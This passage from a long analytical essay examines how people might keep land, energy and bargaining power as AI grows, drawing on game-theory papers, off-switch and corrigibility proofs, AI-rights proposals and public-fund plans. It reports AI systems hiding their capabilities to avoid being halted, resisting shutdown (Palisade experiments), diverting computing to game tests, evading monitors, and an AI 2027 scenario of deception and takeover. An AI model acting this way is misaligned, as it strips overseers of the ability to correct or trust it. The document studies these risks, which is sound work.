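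But kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to those who resisted. This seems closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own account. Aristocrats fit that account better. They kept large estates well into the 20th century, but the House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws in 1911, after the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers to outvote the existing ones.

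It may not matter much to residents of the valley whether AI systems or a few dozen shareholders end up in control, because they could not refuse the campus in either case. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats extreme concentration of the world economy and the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome, and says that AI might also bring unprecedented freedom. Human owners, unlike AI systems, would need air and food themselves, which gives them some reason to keep the Earth habitable but less reason to preserve other people's farms.

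Taxing the owners would also make people more dependent on the government. A worker with both wages and savings can lose one and still have the other. If nearly everyone lived on a payment from the state, a single budget decision could take away most of their income.

### AI systems that speak for people

AI could make governments answer to people better than they do now. Few residents can read a 2,000-page plan for a power line, and officials often hear mainly from those with time to attend meetings. An AI advocate could read the whole plan, ask each household what it cared about, find a route that spared the most homes, and draft a legal challenge if officials ignored that route. A well-aligned AI official would take no bribes and need no campaign donations. If AI made better decisions by people's own standards, refusing to let it decide could harm them.

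This would be a large improvement for people who currently have no lawyer. But the advocate can only present a case, and someone with authority must still have a reason to listen. The outcome also depends on whose wishes the official's AI serves. A system aligned with a government agency would pursue the agency's interests, which could include the revenue from a new campus. One aligned with the president personally would make the president much more powerful. Critics of Kulveit and colleagues reasonably ask why the people in charge wouldn't notice and correct an AI that served the agency at their expense. Those in charge might not want to correct it if it kept the budget balanced and won them elections.

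The advocates could fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that mistakes can become correlated when many institutions depend on shared AI models. If the residents' advocate and the state's planner ran on the same model, both might overlook the same damage to the valley's water supply. Residents would be safer with advocates from rival companies and some human engineers to check the results, though that would cost more and take longer.

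### Zones for robots

*AI 2027* describes people giving up territory voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published this work of fiction in April 2025 to explore a forecast. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are racing each other and set up special economic zones where AI systems can build factories and robots without the usual permits. Both governments do this because the robots produce wealth and weapons, and each fears falling behind.

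By 2030 in the story, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI gets permission to expand into areas where people live because it has captured governments and the media and a lot of money is at stake. It spreads solar panels and factories around the remaining towns for a few months, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. In the other ending, developers slow down and keep control of their AI, but a small committee holds most of the power.

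The story shows how consent could lose its value. The first zones might have been a reasonable bargain, and people could have refused them. By the time the AI asked for more land, the wealth and weapons it had built in the first zones would have made refusal much harder. The story is not evidence that any of this will happen, and because its AI deceives people throughout, it mixes gradual disempowerment with a sudden takeover.

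Governments already create much milder zones. In January 2025 Britain announced AI Growth Zones, which offer data centers quicker planning decisions and better access to power, and named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. Human officials still inspect these sites, and a later Parliament could abolish the zones. A zone would be more worrying if the government couldn't revoke its status, or if closing it would bankrupt the government.

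### Signs in land and energy policy

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, its role in writing laws, and how complicated those laws become, but they don't provide measurements. Some related figures exist for land and energy.

| What to watch for | What people have measured |
|---|---|
| Governments rely on AI companies for revenue instead of workers | Total corporate tax, but rarely AI's part of it |
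| Households pay for power capacity that data centers need | Estimates for some regional grids |
| Higher governments override local refusals | Individual cases, with no standard count |
| Emergency rules cut off households before data centers | The rules are public, and Texas has moved the other way |
| Officials can no longer check or replace an AI system that plans land or power | No regular measurement |
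| Land and energy policy stops following public opinion | Studies of policy in general |

Revenue is the easiest of these to track, and Drago and Laine suggest it as a warning sign. Corporate taxes of every kind provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, according to the figures they cite, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. National governments are therefore still far from depending on AI for most of their revenue.

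The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, attributed 63% of the cost of securing power capacity for 2025–26, or $9.3 billion, to current and expected data centers. Utilities pass much of this cost on to ordinary customers, including households. This is evidence that other people are paying for the data center industry's growth, though regulators could still change who pays.

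Grid planners are also starting to use AI. In April 2025 PJM announced that it would use tools from Google and its sister company Tapestry to speed up decisions on which power plants can connect. This could benefit everyone, because power plants wait a long time to connect. Useful measures would be how often PJM's engineers reject the software's results and whether they could still do the work without it.

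Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 to measure how closely policy follows public opinion. After accounting for the views of rich people and organized interests, they found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on policy. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most of these issues, so middle-income people usually get what they want anyway. Repeating a similar study of land and energy decisions every few years could show whether voters were losing influence as AI grew.

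Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centers than anywhere else in the world and already gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. In March 2025 its supervisors ended a rule that had let developers build data centers on some land without a public hearing, although the intelligence curse would suggest that they'd approve whatever the industry wanted. The supervisors still depend on residents for most of their other revenue and all of their votes, so a county that got 90% of its money from data centers would be a harder test of whether officials would still answer to residents.

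## How much bargaining power people would keep

Loudoun County's supervisors answer to residents partly because they need residents' taxes and votes. A superintelligence might treat people well for similar reasons, if it needed their work or they could seriously damage it. Two papers use game theory to examine how long this leverage would last. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) argues that even a very strong AI that cares nothing for people would usually do better by leaving them something. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that people lose their leverage as AI becomes able to do without them, and that only alignment can then protect them.

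### Why a strong AI might not take everything

Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If governments are still strong enough to punish theft, the AI will buy the zinc, as long as it believes they would carry out the punishment. It won't believe this if punishing the theft would do people more harm than tolerating it. For example, a government probably wouldn't shut down its own power grid to punish the theft of a few tonnes of zinc.

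Thompson then weakens people's position step by step. In one case, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people can move their smelters to a rival's territory, where they will lose less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less. Farms can't be moved, so being able to leave would protect people's equipment and skills much better than their land.

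Even if there is only one such AI and people have nowhere else to go, it may still take only part of the zinc each year, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down to rule a territory taxes his subjects instead of plundering them because he has an "encompassing interest" in what they produce.

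The AI's choice depends on its patience, d, which is the value today of one unit that it will receive next year. If it steals everything, it gets S this year and a smaller amount, s, every year afterwards. If it taxes, it gets T every year. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − d), and stealing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

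d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra zinc the AI could get this year by stealing. The left side is how much less it would get in later years as a result, discounted for the wait. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI will tax people as long as its patience is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, taxing and stealing are each worth 12. At 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 28.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because backups could keep it running indefinitely. As a safety measure, some researchers have proposed training AI systems to care only about the near future. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful system more likely to steal.

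But an AI that expects to live forever may still strongly prefer resources now to resources later. If it could double its industry every month, a unit of zinc now would become 4,096 units within a year, so a unit received next year would be worth only about 0.0002 units today. With the same payoffs, the AI would steal rather than tax, and taxing would become worthwhile only if its industry took at least a year to double.

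In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has one chance to take anything. People can produce only enough to live on, which leaves it little to steal. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. If the zinc it could buy is worth 5 to it and ignoring people is worth 3, it will pay as long as a unit delivered later is worth at least 3/5 of a unit today. People will deliver because, if they didn't, it could seize what they live on.

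The economist Peter Leeson described a real case of this in west central Africa before colonial rule. Traveling middlemen were strong enough to rob the people who produced ivory, rubber and wax, so the producers kept very little in stock, and the middlemen had to advance them goods on credit.

Thompson doesn't claim that people would do well in most of these cases. If an AI taxed people, they would keep a stake only while they remained productive, and they would have no voice because the AI alone would set the rate. By the same reasoning, he argues that a patient AI would give enslaved people food, medical care and education if this increased what it could extract from them.

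### What a bargain guarantees

Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI. As in the earlier model of a machine dividing land, people get a share h of one unit of resources, and the AI can turn each unit it keeps into k units of output, but here the AI may need people's help. If people get enough to sustain their work and infrastructure, the AI produces k(1 − h). Otherwise it produces only a fraction of that, and the fraction measures how independent the AI is of people.

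People's welfare is 1 − e^(−mh), where h is the share of resources they hold and m is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people held all the resources (h = 1) and m was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI raises m to 5, they need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before.

An AI that doesn't care about people will share resources only in return for their cooperation. Suppose it could produce 100 units with all the resources and people's help, but only 50 without their help. If it left people 20% of the resources in return for their help, it could produce 80 with the rest, so both sides could gain. If it could produce 90 alone, it would refuse to give up the 20%.

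The AI would give up at most a share of the resources equal to one minus its independence. Exchange can therefore keep people as well off as before only while independence is below 0.8, provided that sustaining human work takes no more than 0.2 of the resources. If sustaining that work took 0.3, the limit would be 0.7. The AI's capability, k, doesn't affect the limit because it multiplies both what the AI produces with people and what it produces alone.

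Mohseni finds a parallel in biology. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and have survived inside much larger cells for more than a billion years. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing an essential job they had done.

Even when an exchange could leave both sides better off, people might not get good terms. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have without an agreement. For example, a gang might threaten a shopkeeper who earns $5,000 a month with damage that would cost her $3,000 a month. She may agree to pay $2,900. Both prefer this to a fight, but she would be much better off if the gang had never come.

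In Mohseni's model, people's cost of conflict is the fraction of their former welfare that they would lose if bargaining failed. They could lose it without a war, for instance if the AI outbid them for land and energy. If they would lose half, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only about 7.6% of the resources, assuming that this was enough to keep them working. The offer would be the same even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

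Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of capability, independence and other conditions. In 62% of them, some division could have left both people and the AI better off than they would have been on their own, but without alignment, people got such a division in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. If a conflict would destroy 10% of its full output, the largest share it would give up rises by 10 percentage points. To secure a 20% share from a fully independent AI, people would have to be able to destroy more than 20% of its full output. A fixed amount of damage gives them less leverage as the AI becomes more capable. Destroying 30 units would remove 30% of the output of an AI with a capability of 100, but only 3% at a capability of 1,000.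 An AI restrained only by this threat would also be better off without people.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

When people have no leverage left, their share depends on the AI's alignment. Mohseni measures alignment from 0 to 1, as the weight the AI puts on people's welfare, with the rest going to its own output. Leaving people 0.2 of the resources reduces the AI's output by 0.2k and provides 0.63 of human welfare. An AI with alignment *a* gains from this only when 0.63*a* > 0.2k(1 − *a*), which means *a* > 0.2k/(0.2k + 0.63).

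| AI's capability (k) | Alignment needed if AI makes people 5 times as productive | The same, if the AI has all the bargaining power | Alignment needed if AI makes people k times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.61 |

The last column stays the same because people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's productivity grows. A thousandfold increase in k makes each acre a thousand times more valuable to the AI, but people can then live equally well on a thousandth as much land. Mohseni doubts that needs could keep shrinking, since technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

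The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure output and welfare, so an alignment of 0.97 has no meaning by itself. The meaningful result is the trend toward 1, which depends on the AI having an insatiable goal, one whose value keeps growing with capability. Mohseni also ran the calculations with a goal whose value doesn't grow. When independence, the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the median alignment needed was 0.51 for that goal, compared with 0.98 for the insatiable one.

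The table seems to contradict Paul Christiano's view that even very slight concern would be enough to save people, but the two differ mainly in how large a share people would need. If an AI could use billions of galaxies and people needed only a billionth of its resources, the minimum alignment under Mohseni's formula would be less than two millionths at k = 1,000 but more than 0.999 at k = 1 trillion. Slight concern therefore protects people only if the AI eventually has little use for more resources.

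People who also want a voice need a more aligned AI. Mohseni considers people who value being able to correct the AI, and for whom no amount of wealth would make up for losing that ability completely. Suppose they care equally about control and consumption, and full control would give them a 50% chance of correcting the AI. If the AI's goal is worth 1 to it and it has nearly all the bargaining power, it will accept this only if its alignment is at least 0.5. If better oversight raises the chance of correction to 90%, its alignment must be at least 0.64. The required alignment doesn't rise with the AI's capability, but it rises as oversight becomes more effective, because the AI then has more to lose by accepting oversight.

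### Competition among AIs and among people

Several AIs might compete for people's help, which would get people better terms. But none would offer more than that help was worth. At an independence of 0.95, even the most intense competition couldn't raise people's share above 0.05.

Competition could also favor AIs that give people nothing. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources and grow in proportion to what they keep. A misaligned AI that keeps everything will grow faster unless somebody stops it. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half the resources of each one caught, the expected loss is 25%. That is more than the 20% these AIs withhold from people, so they die out. If monitors catch only 30% and still confiscate half, the expected loss is 15% and the misaligned AIs spread.

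The monitors may be AIs themselves, in which case replacing an aligned AI with a misaligned one also reduces the number of reliable monitors. If monitors would catch half of the offenders when all AIs were aligned, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 20% of the population and take over if they make up more. AIs that left people half of everything would need much stricter policing than AIs that left them 1%.

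These results assume that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. That is doubtful while companies decide which models to copy and retire, because customers can leave a model that behaves badly. Mohseni counts such departures as a punishment. The assumption would be more realistic if AIs owned data centers and could use their profits to build more.

People also compete with one another. If an AI needs electricity and ten identical towns could supply it, each town will undercut the others until the winner is no better off than it would be without a deal. The AI might depend completely on electricity and still pay very little for it. Applied Digital needed a site for its data center, but it didn't need Fargo because Harwood offered better terms.

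A group that controls a chokepoint, meaning something essential that the AI can't get elsewhere, is in a much stronger bargaining position. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But that leverage belongs to ASML and the governments that control its exports, and they may not use it for everyone's benefit.

Mohseni worked through an example in which 5% of people control what the AI needs. Even with no alignment, this group remains better off than before AI until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92. For the other 95% to be better off as well, alignment must be 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The groups differ because Mohseni assumed that the 95% would have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they matched the 5% in both respects, they would need no alignment at an independence of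 0.5.

### Bargaining while power shifts

People would probably be negotiating with an AI that was getting stronger. If they could still halt its development, they would do so when they expected a later agreement to be worse than the present one. Halting it might leave both sides worse off. The AI might be willing to promise people a generous share in return for being allowed to continue, but they could not enforce the promise once it no longer needed them.

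In one of Mohseni's examples, when the AI didn't care about people, they halted development and left both sides worse off in 65% of the possible later situations. At an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86%, because the AI's concern for people had improved the present agreement and given them more to lose. It fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

People would also need to know how capable the AI had become. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI would gain by appearing weaker, even if it was aligned and simply valued continuing its work. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it and tests detect the pretense 30% of the time. Hiding its abilities then has an expected value of 70, so it will hide them if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than that. People could therefore lose much of their leverage before they realized it.

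### Withholding work and withholding land

Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether people would still have anything to offer an AI, and less about how it would respond to incentives. Thompson assumes that people would keep making something the AI wants because of comparative advantage. The AI could use its computing for harder work and leave tasks such as producing zinc to people. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people would add something, and that what they add must also be worth more than the resources they live on.

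Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in what people own but might still harm them through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they would pay with if it wanted nothing they had.

An AI would be more dangerous if it needed no human work but still wanted the land. People can keep next year's zinc from the AI by refusing to produce it, but a field would still be there if they stopped farming it. Suppose people farm a valley and pay the AI a tax of 6 a year. If the AI spent 50 on clearing the valley and covering it with solar panels, it could get 20 a year. In Thompson's formula, T is 6, S is 20 − 50, or −30, and s is 20. Taxing is then better for the AI only if its patience is 0.72 or less. A more patient AI will clear the valley because it gives more weight to the higher income in later years, so patience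 makes the land less safe, although it made the zinc safer.

People could threaten to flood or poison the valley, but this would hurt them more than the AI, because solar panels don't need fertile soil. A better threat would be to withhold things that make the site useful, such as a grid connection, roads and repair crews. This would work only until the AI could provide them itself.

The history of the American frontier suggests that people's bargaining power depends heavily on how expensive it is to take their land. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney found that white settlers mostly acquired land from Native Americans through treaties while fighting was expensive. Battles became more common once the United States had a large standing army, whose cost settlers shared with taxpayers elsewhere. Settlers didn't need Native Americans to work the land, so they had little to lose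 by driving them away.

People might keep more influence over how AI uses computing as long as firms still need workers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing to tasks the owners didn't authorize, such as gaming a performance test. When agents divert more computing, firms want fewer workers at the current wage, so wages fall until firms employ everyone again. Each unit of useful computing then earns more profit, and because profit is part of the agents' objective, they divert less than they otherwise would.

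This protection weakens if diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely, because the loss would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion, but this is weak evidence because the estimates came from systems much like the ones being assessed. In Pinter's basic model, the protection also depends on human wages, so it would disappear if firms no longer needed workers.

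### Giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They think current law puts people and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A company that owns an AI may delete it at any time. For example, if the AI's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can expect this, so it has a reason to resist.

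Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would solve the problem by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI improved. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Ordinary trade could work better. People might give an AI computing time for its own goals in return for a cancer treatment, and each exchange would give both sides a reason to keep the peace so they could trade again.

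For example, suppose winning a war would be worth 50 to an AI, trade with people is worth 10 a year, and the AI values each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's. Trading forever is then worth 100, so the AI prefers peace. But if it becomes less dependent on people and trade is worth only 2 a year, trading forever is worth 20, and the AI prefers war. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. Their proposal is for AIs of moderate power, and they write that much stronger systems "may simply not need anything from humans".

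Giving AIs property rights might prevent a war, but it would also let them outbid people for land, so people might still lose their stake in how it is allocated.

### Whether an independent AI would have a reason to harm people

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports similar rights but is less worried about what happens when AI no longer needs people. He argues that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier but also less important to the AI's goals. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to work against them. Their opponents would have a reason if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's governments.

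Hunter-gatherers have lost land without threatening anybody. Between 1997 and 2005, Botswana's government moved out most of the San who lived in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, saying it wanted to protect wildlife and provide services elsewhere. The country's High Court ruled in 2006 that the government had wrongfully deprived them of their land. The San benefited from a court that the government at least partly obeyed, and people might have nothing like it under a superintelligence.

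Barnett recognizes a related objection, that people clear forests and kill wild animals without having anything against them, but he expects AIs to treat people better than that. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But if it also wanted their land, it could leave them worse off without being hostile.

A critic in the discussion below Barnett's post argued that an agreement may amount to extortion even if it is better for everyone than war. AIs could demand part of what people own in return for not attacking, then demand more as people grew weaker. In the end, they might offer a painless death to people who didn't resist. Barnett replied that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed, and that they could probably expect a comfortable retirement. That could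 happen, but the economy could also grow without people sharing in the gains.

### Who would enforce a shared law

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing laws with AI systems than about sharing values. Under shared laws, people could retire and live on income from what they owned. The idea is more plausible if AIs also need those laws to settle disputes among themselves, because an AI that let others seize people's savings might worry about losing its own.

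However, a legal system can reliably protect some groups while excluding others. English kings protected Jewish moneylenders for about two centuries because they could tax them heavily. Repeated taxes had left the lenders with little by 1290, when Edward I expelled all the Jews from England and seized their houses and the debts owed to them. Christian landowners could still rely on the courts to protect their property. AIs could similarly agree to respect one another's property but not people's.

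Mohseni accepts that a law would protect people if it still held after they had lost all their leverage, but asks who would enforce it. If a law reserved a fifth of the world's land for people, human police couldn't make a superintelligence obey it. If another AI enforced the law, people's land would depend on whether that AI cared about them or about the law. To build the law into the superintelligence, engineers would have to solve part of the alignment problem. If AI remained a tool that did whatever its owners wanted, other people's land would depend on how much the owners cared about them.

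## What could make a human share binding

People's share of land and computing would be binding if they kept it even when someone powerful stood to gain by taking it. Proposals to achieve this include new designs for the AI, public ownership, property law and public consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. They differ in whether they give people a stake or a voice, who would enforce them and what the AI or its owners would have to give up. Most could work while AI still needed people, but far fewer would work once it no longer did.

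### A machine that asks first

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for designing AI. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and it should learn about them from how people behave (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*).

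*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) showed why such a machine might let people switch it off. In its model, a robot considering an action can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is considering covering a valley with solar panels. It estimates a 60% chance that the panels would be worth 10 to people and a 40% chance that they would be worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking is worth 6, because a person who knows what she wants will allow the panels only if they are good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

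The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that people want the panels, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking 9.9. If the person also makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.4, so the robot goes ahead. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer her an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that keeps asking is too inefficient to be useful.

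People therefore keep this kind of voice only while they know something relevant that the machine doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proved that an AI that observes everything a person observes has no incentive to defer to her. A superintelligence with sensors all over the valley and a detailed model of every resident might come close to observing everything the residents observe.

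Even an AI that knows less than this may serve its user better by not always asking. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. Code that matches the system is worth 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1, but if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

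Such a machine could thus give people a generous stake while their voice weakened. That might be acceptable if it had understood them correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky about what would happen if it hadn't. In the article's example, an AI has wrongly concluded that people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the color. When people try to switch it off, it could let them, but it would achieve more of its goal by staying on, finding out their favorite color and then making the paperclips.

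Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had told the AI that people couldn't want what they in fact want. He added that if an AI's final picture of human preferences were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. But Russell measures the 0.1% by how much people lose, so his figure is true by definition. An error that looks tiny in the AI's objective can make people lose far more, as the small term for plain output did when a machine divided land. Yudkowsky thinks every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would end up far from human values.

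*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve people, and that getting an AI to do that is an unsolved problem.

### Ranking human control above the task

Another approach is to put human control strictly ahead of everything else the machine does. The machine would first compare plans by whether they obeyed a shutdown instruction, and would consider the task only when choosing among plans that did. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown instructions need this priority. If the machine added the value of obeying to the value of the task, a sufficiently valuable task would justify disobeying. The machine must also prefer being off only when people have told it to shut down, because a machine that always preferred to be off would try to get someone to shut it down.

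*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding changes that are hard to reverse, and doing its task. Nayebi proved that in a game with a single decision, a machine that maximizes the weighted total of the scores will always satisfy the first four before it tries to do the task well.

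The proof depends on a cap on the task score. Suppose the task can add or subtract at most 100 points, and any irreversible step loses at least half a point on the caution score. Weights of 703, 500, 402, 401 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. If the machine acts without approval, its first score changes from +1 to −1 and it loses 1,406 points. It could gain at most 1,405 from truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it waits. Raising the cap to 200 without changing the weights would let it gain 1,605, and it might stop waiting. With an uncapped objective, the possible gain would eventually exceed the penalty under any fixed weights, just as the shadow price of people's guaranteed land grew with the machine's productivity.

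This design gives a voice to whoever the machine asks. If that is an executive at the company that owns it, the valley's residents have no veto. Nayebi also shows that a machine can obey people and still harm them. To guarantee that people benefit on balance, he has to assume that they'll switch the machine off whenever they expect its plan to make them worse off, and that switching it off is safe. People who depended on the machine for food might not be able to switch it off safely.

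The caution score could also give people a stake. It measures how much an action changes the chances of achieving various other goals, and designers could include growing food in the valley among them. But the score is an average, so if the list had 1,000 goals, completely ruining one would lower the score by only a thousandth of a point. With the same cap on the task, caution would need more than 200,000 times the task's weight to prevent that. Giving habitat a separate score, ranked above the task, would be simpler, though Nayebi doesn't propose one.

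Nayebi extends the proof to machines that make many decisions and create other machines, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. His upper limit on the chance of a violation is the designers' errors multiplied by a factor. If the machine values each round 1% less than the one before, that factor is about 170 for 100 rounds and more than 2 million for 1,000. A limit above 100% guarantees nothing. He also bounds the gradual loss of human control, but even if a machine never breaks a rule, the formula allows up to a 99.6% chance that people will lose nine tenths of their control within 100 rounds. Better proofs might tighten both limits.

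The theorem also assumes that the errors are small in every possible situation. Nayebi describes learning accurate scores as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but developers can't test a system in every situation a superintelligence might create. He also proves that no procedure can determine for every altered machine whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

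Today's models don't reliably follow even a simple ranking of instructions. Benavoli and colleagues cite Palisade Research's shutdown experiments, in which most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. Developers usually intend system prompt instructions to outrank a user's.

If engineers could make the ranking reliable, it would have a big advantage over laws and bargains, because the machine's own goals would enforce it and people wouldn't need to keep any leverage.

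### Redistributing wealth before people trade

A government could give people enough property to buy what they need, instead of relying on the AI's goals. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics makes this attractive. Under the theorem, competitive markets can reach any efficient allocation if a government first redistributes what everyone owns. An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Among other conditions, the theorem requires preferences and production to be convex, which roughly means that mixtures are at least as good as extremes and that production doesn't come in large, indivisible lumps.

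Suppose there are 100 acres of land and 100 chips. People spend 80% of their wealth on land and 20% on chips, and an AI spends 20% on land and 80% on chips. A government wants people to end up with 80 acres and 20 chips. It can give each side 50 acres and 50 chips and let them trade, so nobody has to plan who gets which field. One chip will trade for one acre, and people will swap 30 chips for 30 acres. If the government had given people only 10 of each, they would have ended up with about 31 acres and 3 chips after trading.

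Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that superintelligent agents would strain this result. He lists seven conditions that the usual proof would then need, one of which concerns rights that money can't replace. A family might value its right to refuse eviction so much that no payment could make up for losing it. Prices and cash transfers can't give the family that right, so a government can't give people a voice just by increasing their stake, and the law has to protect the right separately.

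Manipulation is another problem. After the government redistributes resources but before it lets people trade, an AI could persuade people that they would rather have virtual worlds than fields. They would then sell their fields willingly, and market prices would not reveal the manipulation.

It might also be hard to say who should receive a transfer. If the government decided to pay every individual equally, an AI could then copy itself a million times. It could also rewrite its own preferences. Perrier thinks a superintelligence might have different preferences in different contexts, and that nothing would establish which ones count. Officials would also need to check that the superintelligence had actually complied with the redistribution, which would be difficult if it were far more capable than they were.

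Large indivisible projects may matter less. A chip factory might need a whole valley or none of it, but such all-or-nothing demands average out across many small buyers. Perrier proves a version of this for a population in which each member is negligible. The proof wouldn't cover a superintelligence that owned half the world's land.

Perrier's theorem shows that the standard proof would no longer work if one of his conditions failed, not that markets would fail. He accepts that other arguments might still work. His claim about inconsistent preferences is also speculative. But the point about rights holds whatever a superintelligence's mind is like.

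### Public funds, token taxes and free computing

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one of the largest redistributions so far. His 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% a year. Sanders estimates this at more than $1,000 per American. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought were bad for the country.

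The plan would therefore give Americans a stake and an indirect voice. It would give people in other countries neither, even if the companies used their land and electricity. If solar farms bid up rents, the land needed to grow one person's all-corn diet might cost $700 a year, which the dividend would just about cover. Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry* rated the idea's chances in Congress as slim.

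Owning the companies would also give the public a reason to want more data centers. The New Republic calls the fund "a profitable, but toxic, asset" because Americans would profit from projects that many of them oppose. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may see the fund partly as insurance against regulation. A government that owned half of a company would lose money by restricting it.

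Byrne (2026), a member of Parliament, shares Sanders's interest in such funds and argues in *A Piece of the Machine* for a British version, a National AI Dividend Fund. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. This is a fair warning about the $7 trillion, because AI companies' share prices could collapse before the fund had paid out much.

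Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, but not the yearly dividend to residents. The dividend depends on ordinary legislation and the state budget, where it competes with schools and roads for money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's Supreme Court ruled the following year that he had the power to do so.

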